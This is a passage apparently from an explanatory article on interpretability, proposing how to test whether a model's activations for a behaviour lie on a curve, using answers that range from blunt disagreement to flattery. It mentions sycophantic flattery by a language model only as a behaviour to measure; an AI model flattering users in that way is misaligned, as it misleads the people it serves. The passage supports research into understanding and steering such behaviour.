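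Even a gradient that changes direction wouldn't prove that the activations lie on a curve, because later layers can respond unevenly to a flat set of activations. To show that the activations are curved, researchers would need examples with several levels of a behaviour, such as answers that range from blunt disagreement to flattery. They could then fit a curve through the average activations at each level and compare steps of equal length along the curve and along a straight line. If following the curve reversed fewer answers with equally good vectors, that would be direct evidence for Wurgaft and colleagues' explanation.
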